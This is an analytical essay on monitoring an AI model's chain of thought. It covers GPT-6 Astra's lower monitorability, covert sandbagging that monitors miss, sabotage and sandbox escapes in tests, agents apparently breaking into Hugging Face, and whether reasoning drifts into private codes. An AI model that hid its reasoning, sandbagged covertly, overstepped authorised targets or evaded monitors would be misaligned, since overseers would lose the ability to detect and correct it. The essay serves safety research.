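OpenAI found the low scores reassuring but didn't know why they were low or whether they would last. It also called the tasks a proxy, since writing in lowercase differs from hiding a plan. It began reporting the score for each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 0.3% on chains 10,000 characters long.

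### Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes from both ordinary tests and adversarial ones, in which testers told Astra to evade a monitor or mentioned that one was present.

In an ordinary test, Astra does a task and a monitor answers a question about it, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer. The monitor sees the reasoning, the actions and final output, or all of these. Its score is:

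g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases where the hint mattered and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

Monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, whether they read only the reasoning or saw everything. For monitors that read only the reasoning, most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, and on several tests it largely closed for longer chains.

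Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheats that follow long reasoning and 40% of those that follow short reasoning, whichever model wrote it. If 80% of Sol's cheats follow long reasoning but only 30% of Astra's do, the monitor catches 80% of Sol's cheats and 55% of Astra's. This difference would disappear if we compared only chains of equal length, but a developer still has to monitor the short chains that Astra writes.

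Shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor. In tests on destructive actions, and on health questions that included a patient's opinion, it stayed harder to monitor even when it reasoned at length. The added information shifted its answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. The small Qwen models did much the same with hints after training with a penalty on their answers.

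In coding tasks that the model could complete only by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary modular code, whereas Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the gap on short chains in these tasks to the monitor's threshold. It considers Astra's wording more ambiguous but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate obfuscation.

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs scored higher on Astra than on Sol, for reasons that varied by task. On some questions, Astra was more open about the hint in its final answers. In one SHADE-Arena task, which required the model to leak confidential figures secretly, monitors caught Astra more often because it was worse at concealing them.

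### Astra under instructions to hide

Astra's controllability was far higher than that of earlier models. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Shorter reasoning can't explain this, because the chains were of similar length. If 1,000 tokens make about 50 sentences and each is equally likely to break the instruction, the three models broke it in about 1%, 4% and 8% of sentences. A modest improvement in reliability in each sentence can therefore raise the score a lot.

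The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, also found an increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. AISI's scores were again much lower for longer reasoning.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to name a historical official while thinking about something other than the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes no written steps, and nothing suggests that the description contributed to the answer, although the output resembles steganographic reasoning.

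OpenAI then tested whether Astra could do a forbidden task without monitors detecting it. Testers instructed Astra to do the task, and the monitors didn't see that instruction.

| Forbidden task | Monitor reading only the reasoning | Monitor reading reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging simulated OpenAI services | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Specialised monitor missed almost nothing |
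| Escaping a restricted environment | Missed some escapes, especially at low reasoning effort | Missed none |
| Attacking a planted target | Caught every attack until testers mentioned the monitor | Caught every attack |
| Deliberately failing questions on dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11%, against nearly 100% for Sol | First layer of OpenAI's production system caught almost none, for either model |

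The figure of under 11% comes from a version in which testers told Astra to avoid detection. When told to sandbag, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, so they sandbagged equally but differed in how well they hid it. Reading actions doesn't help much here because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

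In the sabotage test, the production system also sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the top priority level, which immediately alerts the security team.

The planted-target test is the best evidence that Astra may reveal less of its reasoning even when it isn't told to hide it. Astra rarely attacked the target unprompted, so testers told it to. When they added only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks at the highest reasoning effort it wrote none. A similar notice made no such difference in the sandbagging test, so the effect depends on the setting.

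Astra could also make its cheating less visible in its reasoning when asked to, but not more visible. This gives OpenAI some reason to worry about its monitorability tests, since a misaligned model might be able to distort the results.

### Reasoning that Astra could not hide

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra. In the most direct test, OpenAI gave the model a secret maths problem to solve during a software task. It chose problems that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, so the model had to write out its working. Sol almost completely failed some of the problems under these conditions. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything detected the maths every time.

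OpenAI infers from this that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. That is reasonable for tasks like the maths problem, but it may be too optimistic for others. The monitor knew to look for irrelevant maths, which is easy to spot in a software task. A harmful coding task might need pages of ordinary debugging and only one incriminating decision. A model could write out the debugging and omit the decision, without having to encode its reasoning.

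### Better behaviour and less evidence about it

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

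The number of flags can fall because a model behaves better or because the monitor detects less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found the same ambiguity in its 2025 experiment. The target test is stronger evidence because it measures what the model did, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

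### Recurrent depth

A looped transformer passes its internal state through some of its layers several times, instead of once, before producing the next token. This technique, called recurrent depth, lets the model do more computation without writing more text.

Redwood Research proposes measuring the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through text. For a standard transformer, this is roughly:

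depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is the number of values in each token's internal state, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning does not change this depth, because the count restarts at each written token.

Running every layer twice would double the depth to 17,200. If the model instead passed its internal state from each step to the next, which researchers call latent reasoning, the depth would reach 8.6 million after 1,000 steps. Redwood found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and it considers even a doubling through loops equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

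Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person familiar with the model's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded publicly that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. That allows some looping but rules out latent reasoning over thousands of steps. He didn't say how many loops, if any, Astra uses.

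OpenAI's Tomek Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

Astra seems to be much better than Sol at reasoning without writing it out. AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of competition maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Even a much smaller improvement would let Astra do more without leaving a written trace.

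### Why missing text is a different problem

Korbak's (2025) talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* listed a shift to latent reasoning as a separate threat from drift away from legible English and from direct or indirect training pressure. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 mentally and writes only "4,042" has left out the intermediate steps rather than encoded them, so even a better reader couldn't recover them.

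Researchers can still study a chain of thought that has drifted or become encoded, because they have the text. They can collect uses of a strange word, as they did for o3, reword a passage to see whether the answer changes, or train another model to translate the text. If the model did its reasoning internally without writing it down, they have to examine the network's internal activity instead.

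A language-consistency reward or a set of readable examples can improve the wording of a chain of thought, but neither stops a model from working something out before it writes. Redwood's measure separates these two problems by counting even illegible text as a break in the hidden computation, provided that the model first learned its tokens from human language or similar data. A model that writes perfect English could therefore have a much higher depth than one that writes gibberish.

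Astra also shows some signs of ordinary drift. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, though a reader could generally understand it. AISI expects context to explain some of these phrases. Preliminary evidence suggests that the reasoning may become less legible later in a long task.

### The November study and the March result

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how a model's training and design affect monitorability. The study used two proxies, controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. It found that better text prediction and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability.

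This appears to contradict the March result, in which reinforcement learning lowered controllability. But that result came from one small model trained only on maths, with a reward that didn't depend on following instructions about its reasoning. Such training could easily make a model less likely to follow those instructions while also lengthening its chains of thought.

Training for a model like Astra is much broader. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) says that newer models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI tries to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, but it has to supervise many of these interactions. A model that learns to control its wording in messages may also do so in its chain of thought. Imitating another model's text could also teach it to keep to a particular style.

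These explanations are inferences, but they fit what Korbak said in September while investigating Astra's higher score. He had found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models, and that across several generations it was strongly correlated with how well models performed without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't push controllability in the same direction for every model, so developers couldn't be sure from the March study that more training would keep controllability low.

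According to Inc. Russia, models with greater control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the November tests. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### Responses from OpenAI and its critics

Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main way of checking whether alignment training carries over to new situations, and writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He hopes to reverse some of the decline by learning how different training objectives interact, and to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity. He expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by the level of confidence in monitoring.

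In the system card, OpenAI commits not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment generalises. OpenAI doesn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it.

When recurrent depth was first reported, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called it possibly the worst development for AI safety to date. He recognised that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited, and worried mostly that developers would scale it up. He pointed out that investigators of the Hugging Face incident had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such losses of monitorability. OpenAI reported this one in considerable detail.

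By late October, OpenAI had added another layer to its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity before other models review its reasoning and tool use. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but those agents had written down much of their reasoning, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle agents that write very little.

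The trend continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He argues that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to fix this. That is a little harsh given the new probes, although the probes add another source of evidence and don't make the reasoning itself more informative.

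Another result raises doubts about the monitors. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI had generally found that monitors did better when they had more to read.

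The monitor may have judged the actions acceptable because the reasoning included a plausible justification for them, but OpenAI gives no explanation and doesn't say how many records the comparison covered. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Giving the same records to another company's model would help test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning.

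## Whether the encodings are new or borrowed from human language

Astra leaves out more of its reasoning than earlier models did, but what it writes is still recognisable English. Most of the strange text in earlier models also has familiar parts: o3 wrote "overshadow", the coin-flip model wrote S and D, and QwQ wrote Chinese. Whether a model invented or borrowed a code matters for monitoring, because a code is easier to read when the reader knows where it came from, and a model that can reason only in forms that appeared in its training has fewer ways to evade a monitor.

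### Four meanings of "new"

Text in a chain of thought can be new in four ways:

1. Its form is absent from the training text, like a symbol nobody has used before.
2. Its form is familiar but has a new meaning, as when o3 used "Redwood" for safety testing in general.
3. The habit is familiar but its frequency is new, as when a model that occasionally mixed languages starts to do so constantly.
4. It has a new use in the model's computation. A row of dots, for example, might give the network extra passes in which to calculate, which dots don't do for a human writer.

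The table applies these tests to the main cases. The last column covers text the model stopped writing as well as text it wrote.

| Case | Where the pressure fell | New form? | New meaning? | New frequency? | New use? | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook negotiators, both learning | Value of the deal | Only the word order | Possibly | Yes, repetition | Unknown | Unknown |
| Translation agents | German caption | Only the word order | Yes, "punk" for "child" | Yes, repetition | No | Yes, for the receiver |
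| Agents with no human text | Correct answers | Yes | Yes | Nothing to compare | No | Yes, for the questioner |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Answers and tags | No | No | Yes, language mixing | None shown | Untested, though some switches help QwQ |
| o3 | Results, then example reasoning | Odd strings of known words | Yes, "Redwood" | Yes, "overshadow" | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's penalised model | Chain of thought | No | No | Yes, fewer stated plans | No | Not the omitted plans |
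| Qwen models penalised for their answers | Final answer | No | No | Yes, fewer mentions of hints | No | Not the omitted mentions |
| Coin-flip model | Banned words in the reasoning | No | Yes, R for heads | Yes, single letters | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public in detail | No | A few unclear phrases | Yes, less text | None shown | Yes on hard maths, less on easy tasks |

Only the agents that never saw human text clearly produced new forms, and even they chose among symbols that the researchers supplied. The models that started from human text recombined language they had already learned. The phrase "they parted disclaim marinade" had almost certainly never appeared online before o3 wrote it, but this is weak evidence of a new language, because most sentences in a novel are also new combinations of words.

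In the two cases where a penalty made models leave something out, the only change was how often they wrote it. When a model doesn't write down a plan, there is no code with an origin to trace.

### Reward training on a known body of text

People outside OpenAI cannot search o3's training text, so they can only guess which of the model's verbal habits are borrowed from human language. Two research groups avoided this problem by training models from scratch on text they controlled.

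In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text that included worked solutions in three recognisable formats, two in code and one in prose. They then rewarded correct answers to school maths problems. Within one pass through those problems, the smaller model was writing almost everything in a single code format. That format was already in its training text, so the rewards changed only how often the model used it.

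After reward training, models usually wrote in the format that had worked best beforehand, but the mix of training text could override this. In one run, the model began with 28% of its solutions in a format called TinyGSM and 62% in another code format, then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of the other format in the training text, the model switched to that format instead, even though TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. The 1-billion-parameter model tended to use prose, which is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models abandon ordinary language.

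Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found more than amplification. They taught a model an invented game in which rules replace short strings of letters with single letters. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it takes two steps to reduce "bae":

bae → bc → a

The training text contained only single steps like these. The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing long strings to the right letter within 256 tokens, too few to write out every step of the harder problems.

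During reward training, the model began to merge steps and write "bae → a" directly. After about 12,500 rounds, merged steps outnumbered single steps. Before reward training, the model had solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterwards it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four levels where the full working wouldn't fit, within 16 attempts per problem. Before reward training, it had rarely solved any of these, even with 1,024 attempts. It also learned a merged step that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly to 7 of 9 circuits.

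This is the useful shorthand that the January 2026 project on legibility looked for but did not find. The merged steps are new, but they use the existing letters and rules, so anyone who knows the rules can check "bae → a" in seconds. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare the shorthand to the way chess experts learn to treat several pieces as one pattern, and to lemmas in mathematics, which save people from repeating a proof. They also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts, and that copy produced some merged steps too, so the starting model must have been able to produce a few of them by chance.

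In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) of IBM added a set of meaningless tokens to existing models and had them reason only in those tokens instead of human words. The reasoning became up to 11.6 times shorter, and results were comparable on maths, instruction-following and questions that combine several facts.

These tokens are new in both form and meaning, but the models didn't invent them unprompted. The researchers supplied the tokens, forced the models to use them, and needed a long warm-up before reward training could begin. In the warm-up, a model wrote the new tokens while reading an ordinary worked solution, then had to answer using only the question and the tokens. The tokens therefore began as a compressed version of reasoning in words. The models may instead benefit from the extra passes through the network and not from the particular tokens.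 Shuffling the tokens would test this, because accuracy should fall only if their identity or order matters.

### Does solving new problems require new language?

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that reward training mostly amplifies existing behaviour when a model can already do a task. When it can't, they argue, the model has to discover new behaviour, and it develops new ways of using words as a side effect. In their experiments on tasks the models couldn't already do, the models' language drifted further under reward training than when they imitated examples. Separate runs from the same model and the same data also drifted in different ways.

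If each run develops its own habits, a shared stock of human shorthand can't fully explain them. But the January 2026 project suggests that runs have some habits in common, since words such as "Schedulers" appeared as junk in separate runs. The two results are compatible if the starting model makes some odd words likely and which of them stay depends on chance.

One of Sullivan and Koller's examples shows how hard it is to tell a new meaning from a mistake. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, working on a problem about dog grooming, confused the price of the grooming with the price of the dog. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but a model this small could as easily have made a mistake.

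They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. This sounds like a proof that readable reasoning must cost performance, but it depends on how they measure drift. Their measure is the average KL divergence between what people would write and what the model writes, and it covers the answer as well as the reasoning:

drift = average over questions of KL(human text ‖ model text)

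Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model words its reasoning exactly as people do. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it is right 99.9999% of the time, its drift is 1.06. The drift grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, even though the wording of its reasoning stays the same.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that human-like reasoning is wrong on problems people can't solve, so a model that writes it and still answers correctly must mean something different by it. But the model could also write correct reasoning in plain English. The first proof of a theorem is something almost nobody would have written, yet other mathematicians can read it, so a text's distance from what people usually write is a poor measure of whether people can follow it.

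### Reasoning in rare codes

If models depend on encodings they have seen in training, they should reason badly in rare ones. Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are a convenient test because different shifts follow the same rule but some are much more widely used than others. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that internet forums use a shift of 13 (rot-13) to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shifts of 1 and 3 mostly appear in tutorials.

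*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, decoded 21% of rot-13 messages correctly and none in any other shift. A shift of 12 is no harder than rot-13's shift of 13, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Accuracy didn't always match how common a shift was, though. GPT-4, also an older OpenAI model, did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on rot-13, which was by far the most common in the web text the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of tutorials and forum posts.

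Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), in *All Code, No Thought*, had up to ten models solve maths problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers, using both prompting and fine-tuning. Models could often translate a cipher into English accurately but still lost much of their accuracy on the problems when they had to reason in it.

The strongest models reasoned well in rot-13 but poorly in lesser-known ciphers, and accuracy correlated with how common a cipher was in training text. Fine-tuning on enciphered reasoning helped, but accuracy improved only slowly as the researchers added data.

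*EsoLang-Bench* found a similar gap in programming. Models that scored 85–95% on standard coding tests scored 0–11% in esoteric programming languages, which are rare in training data. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. Designers often make these languages awkward on purpose, so rarity is probably not the only reason for the low scores.

The cipher results are good evidence that models of that period couldn't simply switch to an unfamiliar code and keep reasoning well. They are weaker evidence about gradual drift. Many ciphers break words into fragments that a model has rarely seen, which makes every step harder. A model that calls its grader a "scoreboard" doesn't face this difficulty, because it is still writing an ordinary word. Astra's much greater control over its reasoning is also a reason to repeat the cipher tests on newer models.

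### Borrowed shorthand

In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) objects that discussions of strange reasoning tend to assume a model is inventing a more efficient language. 1a3orn lists five other possible causes. The strange text could be a useless leftover from successful attempts, filler that helps a model get unstuck, deliberate concealment, random drift, or the result of a conflict between two learned habits.

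Several of these causes have human parallels. One reader of the essay described chanting "math math math" internally to get into the right frame of mind. Another pointed out that the rows of dots in GPT-5's reasoning nearly always contained exactly 16, so the dots probably weren't used to count anything. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, often store long runs of dots as single tokens because such runs are common in web text, so the number may reflect the model's vocabulary rather than its reasoning.

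The essay suggests testing for most of the causes by deleting the odd words. This should greatly reduce performance if the words are a better language, but barely affect it if they are leftovers. A working language should also have a few very common words and many rare ones, as human languages do. Ramji and colleagues found this pattern in their meaningless tokens, but many random processes also produce it, so it is weak evidence of meaning.

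DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered performance. 1a3orn therefore doubts that random drift is the whole explanation, since discouraging random drift should not hurt performance. That inference is weak, because adding any second goal to a reward can lower performance on the task.

1a3orn argues that English already provides fine distinctions, such as the difference between a "robust" plan and a "reasonable" one, so a model that needs those distinctions has little reason to invent private ones.

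The same writer has since read hundreds of chains of thought from open models and concluded that they imitate human shorthand. The main example is DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty. Late in a long chain of thought, the model drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names. On puzzles about events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

These abbreviations save letters but not tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. A code that developed to reduce length should have used fewer tokens, so the model seems to have copied the style of human notes.

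V3.2 also makes typos like those people make. In one passage it wrote 到 where the Chinese phrase for "don't know either" needs 道. Both characters are pronounced *dào*, and people who type Chinese by its sound can easily select the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from text that people typed.

This is persuasive evidence about form, but it doesn't rule out drift in meaning. An accidental change of meaning needn't save tokens either, and the writer concedes that the argument doesn't address such drift. The abbreviations also come from a model solving closed puzzles, whereas o3's odd vocabulary appeared on science questions and in alignment tests.

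Even some of o3's words have plausible human sources. Readers of the typology essay disagreed about where "watchers" came from. One thought it resembled religious language about beings who can read minds. Another thought that anyone asked to write down their thoughts would consider who might read them.

### When the reader is the problem

Some reasoning seems unreadable only because the reader lacks the background. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means "Only owners can merge." The original puzzles most people, but its dense jargon all comes from programmers, who already say that they "land" a change when they add it to a project and that a check "gates" a release.

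GPT-4o marked some of QwQ's foreign-language passages as illegible, although a bilingual reader could probably follow them. Human writers also vary greatly in how much they pack into a sentence, so reasoning could become much denser than it is now and still be English.

Jargon becomes clearer with experience because its users agree on what it means, but "overshadow parted illusions" doesn't fit that pattern. Apollo's researchers had read a great deal of o3's reasoning and still couldn't give some of its words a fixed meaning. Their experience helped them understand "watchers" but not "illusions".

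### Language without an outside listener

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* argues that we should expect drift when a text has no outside listener. Listeners slow language change and also force speakers to repair the losses it causes. Old English used word endings to mark who did what to whom, so speakers could vary the word order. As those endings wore away, speakers settled on a fixed word order so that listeners could still tell whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog.

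The model has to read its own text, so the text must preserve any distinction the model needs later in the problem, but it can mark that distinction in any way. People's private notes are similar, except that the writer of a note may forget what an abbreviation meant, while the model reads its chain of thought back immediately.

The essay compares o3's style to Llanito, the mixture of Spanish and English spoken in Gibraltar, where someone might say "Llévate el brolly que it's raining cats and dogs." Llanito's Spanish and English words keep their usual meanings, so an outsider who knows both languages can follow most of it. Knowing more languages doesn't help with o3's "overshadow", so Llanito is a better comparison for R1-Zero and QwQ. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing always counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too.

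Llanito also has a community of speakers who correct each other, and children who must learn it from them. Experiments with the early agents suggest that such a community matters more than just having a listener. The agents that never saw human text had to understand each other perfectly, yet they settled on codes that no person could have guessed. Two agents that had learned together could use "Mike has a hat" to mean something that human listeners missed. Messages stayed closer to English when the listener was frozen or when each round began with a new learner. A language seems to stay stable when some of its listeners don't adapt to the speaker.

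A single model that reads its own reasoning has no such listener, but it has habits learned from its training text. The cipher results suggest that these habits strongly favour familiar forms. They constrain meanings less, because a model can reuse a familiar word in a new sense without making its own reasoning any harder. Given the two arguments together, we would expect familiar words whose meanings slowly change, and o3's reasoning before safety training fits that description fairly well.

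### Text written by earlier models

A form that is unlike human writing may still be borrowed, because models now learn from each other. All three solution formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiment came from other models. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral wrote the code, and Llama 3.1 wrote the prose. When reward training pushed the small model towards TinyGSM, it amplified GPT-3.5's style. A researcher who compared the result only with human solutions could have mistaken that style for the small model's own invention.

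This complicates the evidence on o3. Researchers compared its vocabulary with web text from around 2017, before chatbots were common. That was a sensible way to measure how far o3 had moved from human writing, but the comparison can't separate words that o3 started to overuse from words it picked up from an earlier model.

Web text is also becoming a less reliable sample of human language as people publish more of what models write. If programmers paste enough Claudish into public code, later models will learn it in pretraining, and some programmers may start using it themselves.

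Models can inherit natural-looking reasoning from earlier models, as well as strange reasoning. Redwood Research recorded that graders at both OpenAI and Anthropic had access to some chains of thought, and later models may have learned tidier prose from the models this affected. Readable reasoning from either company's models is therefore weak evidence that models keep to human language on their own.

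### How researchers could settle the origin

One check is to sample the model from before reward training and look for the same forms. Abdulsalam and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts per problem, which can miss rare forms. A form that appears once in every 1,000 attempts has a 36% chance of never appearing in 1,024, but it would appear about 1,000 times in a million training attempts, often enough for reward training to amplify it. A more sensitive method is to take a passage from the trained model and measure the probability that the earlier model gives to each odd word in it. This would detect even a probability of one in a million, without needing the word to appear in a sample.

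A search of the training text could directly find the source of a form. It needs an open corpus that labels human and machine-written text separately, and it has to look for patterns as well as exact strings. Qwen3-4B's merged steps used new variable names each time, so a search for the exact text would have found nothing even if the same trick were common in the corpus. A search for "overshadow" would find thousands of ordinary uses, none of which would explain o3's use of the word.

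Researchers have to follow a word through training to detect a change in its meaning. OpenAI did this with o3's words for oversight and also found that some meanings were loose. "Redwood" usually related to deception, evaluation or alignment, but o3 also associated it with mine safety and a pharmaceutical quality bot, apparently while recalling or inventing similar tasks.

o3 also came to reason about graders more often, so a raw count of a word like "scoreboard" can't show by itself that the meaning changed. Researchers could correct for this by looking only at passages that mention a grader, then measuring how often the model calls it a "scoreboard" instead of a "grader". Suppose that at an early checkpoint 10 passages mention a grader and 1 of them says "scoreboard", while at a later one 100 mention it and 10 say "scoreboard". The word has become ten times as common, but the model's choice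 of term hasn't changed.

Finally, researchers could give the text to unrelated models. If models from several companies can predict the next step from a strange passage, its meaning probably comes from training text they share. If only the model that wrote the passage can use it, it is more likely a private convention. Researchers should also test the models on a version with the odd words deleted, because a capable model might work out the next step from the surrounding English, as a human reader can with o3's argument about sandbagging.

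Sullivan and Koller's result suggests also testing whether copies of the same starting model, given separate reward training, can read the reasoning. If a copy can't, that would indicate that the change arose in the tested model's own training run. Successful reading by another company's model is harder to interpret, because developers train their models on each other's published output and that model may have learned the odd words from the model under test.
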